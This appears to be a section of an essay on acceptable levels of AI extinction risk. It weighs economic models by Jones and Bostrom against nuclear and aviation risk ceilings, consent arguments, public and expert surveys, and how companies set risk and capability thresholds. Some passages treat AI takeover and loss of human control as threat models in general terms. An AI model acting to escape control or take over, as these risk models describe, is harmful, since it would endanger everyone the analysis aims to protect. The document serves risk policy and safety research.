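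### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones's second paper takes it for granted that AI will be built. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same value of a life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to each person. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's entire output to be rid of a 1 percent risk. Spread over 20 years, this comes to about 6 percent of GDP a year. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. (Jones concedes that there is little sense that this was the right amount.)

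Willingness to pay is only an upper limit on what to spend, since the spending also has to reduce the risk. Jones's baseline model assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even with these modest assumptions about safety research, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, about $13,400 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

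The other cases show what the result depends on:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more present-day population | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1 percent, or if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent and the other inputs varied widely. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly worked.

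This is consistent with the cutoffs in the first paper. A planner who would accept a 29 percent chance of extinction for the sake of longer lives should still pay a great deal to reduce it to 28 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar position with a model of AI takeover. In that model, a planner with realistic risk aversion pays large sums to reduce the risk of extinction, and may decline to build the technology at all if the risk can't be brought to zero. If utility is unbounded, the planner may build it despite the risk, but still pays heavily for safety. The case for spending on safety is therefore much stronger than the case for or against building, and a company can act on it without first deciding how risk-averse it is.

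### The deaths that delay would fail to prevent

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make extinction by AI a serious subject, has since argued for accepting the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who play roulette would be safe if they didn't play, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He compares humanity instead to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die without it.

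The simplest version of the argument uses only life expectancy. The average person alive now has about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it then lengthens the average life if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below 97 percent. If AI adds only 20 years, the cutoff falls to 33 percent.

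This extends Jones's result about longevity, with no discounting and no ceiling on the value of extra years. Bostrom admits that most people would turn down a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and later versions of the model allow for such caution. The 97 percent figure also depends on treating a risk to everyone as the sum of the risks to each person. A footnote says that *p* could stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. A launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would therefore pass the test, since the average is 56 years, though most people would regard it as an atrocity. Jones's models add up individual risks in the same way, and Jones acknowledges that treating extinction as worse than an equal number of scattered deaths could lower the cutoffs.

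Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk and credits Bostrom as a major influence, was appalled by the calculation. *Full speed ahead!* argues that it replaces what people want with what would maximise their years of healthy life. Häggström expects that an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A calculation of total benefit cannot settle whether it is acceptable to impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it.

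Bostrom's claims are more modest than the headline number suggests. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. In the discussion below the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, one critic predicted that readers would drop such caveats and remember the surgery metaphor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) with the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

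### Whether future generations count

Bostrom counts only people already alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future people for later work. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If those people count, the loss is far greater than eight billion lives, and an extra thousand years of life for the present generation looks small by comparison.

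Some of Bostrom's critics consider the restriction indefensible. One pointed out in the same discussion that any earlier generation could have used the argument to stake humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view isn't right all things considered but may be part of the right view, and that governments in practice do far more for current citizens than for people who might live in future millennia. Another participant cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. The critic replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive led happy lives. Both descriptions of public opinion could be true, since people can care about humanity's survival without wanting to give up much for it.

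Jones tested what happens when a planner gives the future more weight. With risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption and no change in the death rate, the highest acceptable risk drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the very large number of future people would live longer too.

The second result is a longtermist argument for recklessness only if, as Jones's model assumes, a society that refuses AI goes without its medicine forever. If a later generation could build the same technology more safely, future people would still get their long lives and would lose almost nothing from the delay. Jones's model also measures death and extinction in the same units, which hides a difference between them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a theoretical economics paper, observes that a family can partly make up for the death of one member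 by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction. The paper also finds that extinction risk always makes people more impatient. People who think the future may not happen have less reason to invest in it, including in measures that would make extinction less likely.

Governments may not need to settle how much future people count. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't adopt a longtermist policy, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people now alive to reduce existential risk. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's 15.8 percent is an example, since its calculation includes no weight for future generations.

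### Whether waiting lowers the risk

A 97 percent cutoff comes from comparing launching superintelligence today with never launching it, a choice hardly anyone faces. Bostrom writes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite global ban, seem to favour building it eventually. So most of his paper is about how long to wait.

During each year of delay, some people die who might have lived to benefit from superintelligence. Safety research meanwhile makes the launch less dangerous. Waiting is worthwhile until the year's fall in risk is no larger than the year's losses. If *h* is the share of people lost each year and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to about

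*p*\* ≈ *h* / (*h* + *k*).

Bostrom sets *h*, the constant yearly death rate, at 2.5 percent, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. If the risk starts at 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year (*k* ≈ 0.105), the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 5 percent, it is best to launch immediately. The delay is longest when research makes steady but slow progress, because very fast research soon makes the risk low enough to launch, and very slow research reduces it too little to justify waiting.

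However, the model's death rate is much too high for the next few years. It implies that more than 200 million people die each year, whereas the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Deaths are concentrated in old age, and most people alive today aren't old, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. The table changes only the loss from a year of delay. The third row treats humanity's survival as what matters, so the loss from waiting is the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, destroys humanity first. The 0.1 percent in that row is illustrative.

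| Cost of waiting | Lost per year (*h*) | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Delay if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Deaths at the actual current rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

(The first two rows include a small correction for the years people live before the launch. The 11 years would be somewhat shorter in reality, because today's population would grow older during the wait.)

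The third row applies a rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Binder also worried that it would be rational for selfish actors, who care about their own survival, to accept higher risks. The table supports this, since two people who agree on the risk and how fast it is falling can disagree by decades about when to launch, depending on whose interests they count.

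Changing other assumptions has smaller or less regular effects. If Bostrom discounts future years at 3 percent, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay goes back to zero.

### A short delay, and when to take it

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. One version of the model assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent a year for one year, and 5 percent a year for the next five. If the system is ready now, the best pause is about 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, which is long enough to get the faster reductions in risk. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the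 developers can also run safety tests, a rule that moves the launch earlier when tests go well and later when they don't is better than a fixed date.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), saving a pause for later in this way makes sense only if stronger models make safety research more productive and findings from weaker models go out of date. The gain must also outweigh the danger of developing the stronger models without the extra protection. Bostrom's slogan depends on this being true, but it may not be if the systems become dangerous before anyone recognises that it is time to pause.

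Pauses can also go wrong in practice. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including work moving to less careful countries and a temporary moratorium becoming a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive afterwards. Some of these dangers could make a pause backfire, but they don't increase the number of deaths during a short one.

A rough upper limit on those deaths is 170,000 a day, or about 124 million over two years, which is 1.5 percent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of them from its first day, a two-year pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that all the competitors observe and finds a far larger reduction. In its main scenario, the probability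 of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if developers race and 6.7 percent if they all stop for 24 months. With a slower takeoff, the figures are 87 and 26 percent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about safety research, and a company that stopped alone couldn't expect the same benefit. But even if the modeled reduction were 40 times too large, the two-year pause would still save more lives than it lost.

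## How much risk one group may impose on everyone else

Jones and Bostrom add up gains and losses as if humanity were one person deciding about its own life. But a few companies would be taking a risk that eight billion people would bear. Regulators of dangerous industries usually start by limiting the risk that an operator may impose on other people. Benefits to the rest of society don't ordinarily entitle the operator to exceed that limit.

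### Ceilings in aviation and nuclear power

American aviation regulators expect any single failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, covers how manufacturers calculate such probabilities. The number comes from a limit on the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can account for a hundredth of that limit, or one accident per billion hours.

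Britain's limits on nuclear risk go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. In 1986 the inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk is tolerable. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they put up with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and still want it reduced, whereas they accept a risk when they are content to leave it alone.

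The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), today's nuclear regulator, attaches numbers to these ideas in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation. Under the draft, a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Workers may face up to 1 in 1,000 a year. For accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more, the two thresholds are stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Risktec, a consultancy, describes the limits for individuals as generally accepted internationally for hazardous industries.

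These ceilings are somewhat flexible. An old plant may run above the unacceptable level if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable way exists to reduce the risk soon. Inspectors then want a plan to reduce it as quickly as possible, and they consider shutting the plant if there isn't one.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the two levels, British operators must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. If a reactor gives its neighbours a 1 in 50,000 chance of death each year, the risk is below the ceiling, but the operator must still add any further safeguard that is reasonably practicable. The key case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, was about whether a mine operator could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. HSE explains that the Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures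 needed to remove it.

Regulators have traditionally tilted this weighing towards safety by letting an operator refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a filter would prevent £1 million of harm, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify paying up to £1 million for it, while the gross disproportion test might require the operator to pay two or three times as much. Both this multiple and the amount of risk considered tolerable are political choices that may change. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that one court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and that the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) proposes replacing it with simple proportionality. The review also recommended that the government decide how much risk is tolerable, instead of leaving this to individual regulators. In March 2026 ministers told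 the UK Parliament that an independent panel would examine how regulators and industry interpret the framework.

Under a duty like ALARP, a frontier developer with a low risk estimate would still have to adopt every safeguard whose cost was proportionate to the risk it removed. When the possible harm is human extinction, a great deal of spending is proportionate, as Jones's figure of 15.8 percent of GDP suggests.

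### Ten percent against the ceilings

Hubinger's estimate is equivalent to about 1 percent a year. This is roughly 100 times the level that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public, and 10,000 times the level they consider broadly acceptable. HSE's list of everyday risks gives the same 1 in 100 annual chance of death for someone who spends five hours every weekend rock climbing alone. A few enthusiasts choose to take that risk, but the risk from AI would fall on everyone, including babies.

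Much lower estimates also exceed some of the ceilings. The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period. Its last two rows come from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Estimate of human extinction from AI | Chance per year | Compared with the ceiling for one person's death (1 in 10,000) | Compared with the ceiling for 100 or more deaths (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 105 times | 1,050 times |
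| Median AI expert: 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 4 times | 39 times |
| Median superforecaster: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | half | 5 times |

Even the superforecasters' estimate would be too high for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people. It is below the ceiling for an individual's risk of death, but the ALARP duty would still apply. Spreading the risk evenly until 2100 is also generous. If all 0.38 percent fell within a single decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be about four times the ceiling for individuals. ONR's draft warns inspectors about this kind of averaging, and says that operators shouldn't justify a dangerous period merely because it is short.

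One weakness of this comparison is that the nuclear figures are based on industrial experience, and operators compare them with best estimates from models of equipment failure, whereas the AI figures are degrees of belief. If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the ceiling for individuals, but if it is a thousand times too high, the risk would be well below that ceiling. The table therefore shows how far off an estimate would have to be for AI development to comply with a safety limit, but it can't establish that AI development breaks one.

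Nuclear regulators, however, don't relax their demands on operators because a risk is uncertain. When nobody knows the risk well, ONR's inspectors may focus on how bad an accident could be, and operators are supposed to make cautious assumptions to compensate for what they don't know. A company that estimated a 10 percent chance of its reactor killing people nearby probably wouldn't get a licence by explaining that the estimate was only a guess.

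A second weakness is that the limit of 1 in 10,000 protects an individual living near a plant, whose death society would survive. ONR has no number for an accident that kills everyone. The closest rule in its draft covers radioactive releases so large that protective measures would have no limit in time or area. Operators should show that such a release is physically impossible or, "with a high degree of confidence", extremely unlikely. No frontier developer could currently meet that standard for the risk of human extinction.

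Each ceiling also applies to a single site or aircraft, while Hubinger's estimate covers AI development by every company and government. If five companies were equally responsible for the whole risk, each company's share would still be about 20 times the ceiling for individuals.

The aviation comparison depends on exposure time. One percent a year is about 1.2 in a million per hour, which is only 12 times the objective for all of an aircraft's systems. But passengers are exposed to that risk only while they are flying. At that objective, someone who flies 20 hours a year has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from a system failure that year, about one five-thousandth of Hubinger's yearly figure.

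### Whether a small chance of killing someone wrongs them

Philosophers disagree about what could justify a regulator's ceiling on risk. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, aims it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the shooter wronged the stranger anyway, which suggests people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives. But every driver has some chance of killing a pedestrian, and if that violated the pedestrian's rights, hardly any activity would be permissible. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

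Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to defend a right against risk imposition from the objection that it would forbid almost everything people do. Under the first, imposing a risk violates the right only above some threshold. Under the second, people may infringe the right if they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection appears to defeat the right unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies and why.

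Compensation can't work after extinction. Companies could compensate people in advance, for example with a share of their profits, but nobody could refuse the offer. Thresholds look more promising, and the British ceilings provide numbers, but they don't provide the moral explanation Holm is looking for. Risktec notes that HSE chose a limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers because people in high-risk jobs already faced about that much risk. That makes the limit realistic, but the fact that an industry already imposed a risk doesn't show that it was entitled to do so.

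The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. He argues that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic more or less meets this condition. Drivers endanger a cyclist, but the cyclist depends on ambulances and delivery vans, probably drives sometimes, and is protected by the same traffic laws.

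AI development is a much worse fit. A small number of people at a handful of companies make the decisions, and they and their investors are likely to gain if it succeeds. A farmer in Malawi would bear the same chance of extinction but poses no comparable danger to them in return. The farmer might still benefit overall, since poorer people can accept more risk under Jones's formula, but only if the gains reach the farmer. That depends on prices, taxes and political decisions that nobody has made yet.

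AI developers would die in the catastrophe too, unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the chimney. This is some evidence that those who favour going ahead sincerely believe the risk is worth taking, but it doesn't entitle them to impose that risk on others.

### Häggström's taxi

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5.

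Häggström concedes that the two cases differ. Nobody knows the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, far more is at stake on both sides, and the driver at least asked the passengers. He argues that each difference makes restraint more important for Altman than for the driver.

His argument about the stakes is the least convincing. A gamble should be judged by how the possible gain compares with the possible loss, and multiplying both by the same amount doesn't change that comparison. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of death reduces life expectancy by about 146 days. That is about 42,000 times the five minutes the passenger would save by taking the risk. Few people who have tried to estimate the benefits of advanced AI would consider them so trivial, and in Bostrom's calculation they are larger than the expected loss.

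The analogy is stronger if the choice is between releasing one product now and testing it for another six months, because little is lost by waiting. But the 1 percent looks too high for a single current model, and even Hubinger rates that risk as low. OpenAI released GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but that was the most likely result even if the risk was 1 percent.

Not knowing the probability doesn't automatically favour restraint, since the true figure could be lower than 1 percent as well as higher. Häggström makes a better argument by placing the burden of proof on developers. He wants them to show that a model's risk is small before they deploy it, and he believes their current tests can't show this. Nuclear operators already have a similar duty. They must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough.

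The point about permission is the strongest because it applies even when the benefit isn't trivial. Suppose one of the passengers is having a heart attack and could die without those five minutes. Jumping the gap might then be a reasonable gamble for that passenger, and the others might agree to it, but the driver should still ask them.

Häggström cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some people worried that the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Three physicists studied the possibility and thought it very unlikely, although they still called further work "highly desirable" in their 1946 report. The project's leaders went ahead without consulting the rest of humanity. They did not know at the time, as scientists do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

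### One gamble or many

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2 percent, partly because AI might rescue humanity from other dangers. Häggström says only that his is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits.

He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. But he is reluctant to say such a risk should be forbidden on that basis alone, because the reasoning is close to Pascal's wager.

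His warning about the Faust parameter is more useful. If a 2 percent risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, a company could say the same about GPT-6, and its competitors could say it about each of their models. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, extinction would be more likely than survival. To keep the total at 2 percent across 35 releases, each could carry a risk of at most 0.06 percent, and competing companies would have to share that total. Aircraft engineers similarly divide one limit among 100 failure conditions.

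*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on LessWrong, extends the accumulation argument. It argues that people who accept a chance of extinction once will find equally good reasons to accept it again, until humanity dies out, so the only safe time to refuse is now. One reply was that superintelligence may be different, since success could bring lasting safety and end such gambles.

This reply works if the other dangers are large enough. Suppose they carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them completely. A one-time 2 percent risk of extinction from building it would then be offset in about 20 years, and a 10 percent risk in about 105. A commenter in the same discussion called the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI "vanishingly small" for the foreseeable future. If that's right, offsetting the risk would take far longer,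 and waiting for a safer method would add little risk of extinction.

### Consent, and the people who lose from delay

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a risky operation. Häggström, citing Hansson, doubts that this rule can be extended to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal would stop any large project, and most technological progress would end. Hansson says that without a veto, people can't opt out, so calling the arrangement informed consent is misleading.

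Häggström would settle for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive took a similar view of nuclear power in 1988. It held that public debate, representative institutions and the law should decide whether society runs such risks, and that the people who have to bear them, not just experts, should make the final judgement.

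An election covers only one country, however. American voters could authorise American companies to endanger Americans, but they have no authority to accept the risk for Indians or Brazilians. An agreement among many governments would cover more of the people at risk, but some of those governments don't represent their citizens, and children and future generations have no vote anywhere.

Delaying superintelligence also affects people who haven't consented, including any who die during the delay and whom AI might have saved. A rule requiring everyone's consent would therefore forbid both building superintelligence and delaying it. Anyone who thinks the lack of consent counts more heavily against building needs a further premise, such as that killing people is worse than failing to save them.

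Medical research already relies on that premise. Researchers may not give an experimental drug to people who haven't agreed to take it, even if recruiting volunteers delays a treatment that would save others. Yet society does let some people endanger bystanders to help those in need. Ambulance drivers may go through red lights with their sirens on, under public rules, although this puts other road users at slight risk. The harm caused by delay can therefore justify imposing a small risk on everyone if a public authority has set the limits. It much less clearly justifies a 10 percent risk that a company decides to impose on its own.

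### What the public would accept

Few surveys have asked people what probability of catastrophe they would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians in which half wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life. Bostrom's simplest calculation, in which AI also adds 20 years, allows a risk of up to 33 percent. The survey partly supports Häggström's guess that an average person would find a 1 percent risk absurd, though the other half of respondents evidently didn't rule it out.

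Eighty percent of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent. Most would support a delay of 50 years. At current rates, around 620 million people would die over ten years, or between 7 and 8 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented, even if "catastrophe" means that everyone dies. The respondents may have doubted that AI would save so many, they may think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or they may not have thought about the deaths, since it is easy to support a delay in a survey.

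Noetel gives more prominence to another result, that 94 percent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This shows less about what people would give up for safety, because the question included no trade-off. His claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying also needs care. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so the claim implies 600,000 deaths a year from AI, or roughly five full Dreamliners a day, and AI is not causing deaths at that rate. The comparison turns a disputed chance of one huge disaster into a steady yearly toll, so it carries all the uncertainty of the forecasts behind it.

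The survey also suggests that people don't want the companies to decide for them. Only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74 percent were more worried about too little regulation than about too much.

### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Noetel also helped lead this study.

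The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, and rated only those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming nobody would take additional precautions, and once assuming people would take practical and cost-effective ones. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

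| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With new precautions, five were still above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues say many risk frameworks would class a 10 percent chance over five years as "intolerable". That is certainly true of a 10 percent chance of a million deaths, but in this study a financial loss with no deaths can also count as a catastrophe, which the nuclear ceilings don't cover. This definition probably helps explain why even false information scored 12.8 percent. The percentages are not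 chances of extinction, and they can't be added together because one disaster could fall under several headings.

The experts were clearer about responsibility. For nearly every risk, they rated the developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible, and they gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but only minimally or moderately responsible. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

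The panel wasn't a neutral sample, because some experts nominated themselves, 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who specialise in a risk may well overestimate it. This is a serious problem for the probabilities but matters less for the responsibility ratings, where the disagreements were largely about values. But the responsibility scale combined what an actor ought to do with what it is able to do and how much of the harm it causes, so a high rating doesn't show which of these the experts had in mind. For example, a government might score highly because it has the power to act, while a developer might score highly because it creates the danger.

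British nuclear regulation gives prime responsibility for safety to the company that holds the site licence, which cannot delegate it. A separate regulator judges whether the company has met its duty.

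## How companies turn acceptable risk into thresholds for action

A British nuclear operator can compare its estimate of the yearly chance of a fatal accident with the regulator's ceiling. Frontier AI developers rarely make a comparison like this. They test what a model can do, and they add safeguards or stop work when its abilities reach a level they chose in advance. Each company sets these levels in a safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds when it finds them. The levels limit risk only if the company chose them with some amount of risk in mind, and most published frameworks don't state one.

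### Two kinds of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set out the distinction that later work relies on. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm beyond which a company or regulator won't accept a risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers set safeguards and stands in for a direct measure of risk. (A third kind counts the computing power that went into training. The three researchers consider it useful only for picking out models that deserve a closer look.)

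Risk thresholds are the more principled kind because they concern the harm itself. Harm depends on a model's abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well everyone else is prepared. Without a risk threshold, a company might tolerate ten times as much danger from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without noticing. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once an expensive model is ready for release, that whatever risk the tests revealed is acceptable.

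Evaluators can test a model's abilities but not the probability of an attack, and a strict limit on estimated risk gives a company a reason to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. To discourage underestimates, a regulator could require a company to split each scenario into stages and ask different assessors about each one.

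### From a limit on harm to a test score

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, sets out a detailed six-step procedure for the estimates. Analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate. The main ones are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each stage of an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success would do. Analysts then estimate the risk without AI and pick indicators, such as benchmark scores. Finally, they estimate how much a model with a given score would change each quantity, and combine the results.

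The following example adds a risk threshold at the start and safeguards at the end. All its figures are invented, and "attack" means any deliberate act that would kill at least 1,000 people.

Suppose a company sets a risk threshold under which its model may add no more than 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an attack. The threshold is in percentage points because a relative increase is a poor measure of harm. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

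The company then estimates the risk without AI. Say there are five attempts a year, and each has to get through three stages. If each stage succeeds one time in ten, a whole attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, and the yearly risk is

5 × 0.1% = 0.5%.

This is the baseline risk. (Strictly, the multiplication gives the expected number of successful attacks, but for numbers this small it is almost the same as the chance of at least one.)

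A highly capable model might convince more people that an attack is feasible, which raises the number of attempts to eight, and it might also help at every stage. If the success rate of each stage rises from 10 to a little over 14 percent, an attempt becomes three times as likely to succeed, and the yearly risk is

8 × 0.3% = 2.4%.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Here it is 1.9 percentage points, more than seven times the limit.

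To find the capability threshold, the company repeats the estimate for less capable models. The table uses a hypothetical test of relevant knowledge and skills, on which this model scores 80 percent.

| Model's test score | Attempts a year | Success per attempt | Yearly risk | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 0.10% | 0.50% | — |
| 20% | 5 | 0.11% | 0.55% | 0.05 points |
| 40% | 6 | 0.12% | 0.72% | 0.22 points |
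| 60% | 7 | 0.20% | 1.40% | 0.90 points |
| 80% | 8 | 0.30% | 2.40% | 1.90 points |

A model exceeds the limit at a score just above 40 percent. The company could set its capability threshold there, or somewhat lower to allow for abilities its testers fail to bring out. Its staff can then run the test on each new model and compare the score with the threshold, instead of estimating the probability of an attack each time.

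The last step is to attach safeguards to that level. Suppose filters and checks on users remove 90 percent of the increase that the most capable model causes. Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is then

0.5% + 0.1 × 1.9% = 0.69%.

To keep risk within the limit, the safeguards must remove at least 1 − 0.25/1.9, or about 87 percent, of the increase.

A company could instead limit the total risk, and the choice can change the decision:

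| | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Added by the model | 1.9 points | 0.19 points |
| Total risk | 2.4% | 0.69% |
| Limit of 0.25 points added | fails | passes |
| Limit of 1% in total | fails | passes |
| Limit of 0.6% in total | fails | fails |

Limits on total risk are awkward for crimes that people would commit even without AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of how regulators treat accidents that kill 1,000 people. Britain treats a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. The baseline in the example is already 50 times the British figure, and no AI company could lower it by changing its model, which is a good reason to judge a company by the risk it adds. But the invented allowance of 0.25 percentage points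 is 25 times the British figure, so a regulator used to such limits would probably find it far too generous.

The baseline matters much less for loss of control. In a world without AI, no AI system could escape human control, so the whole risk is marginal, meaning that it is added by AI.

### Where the estimates come from

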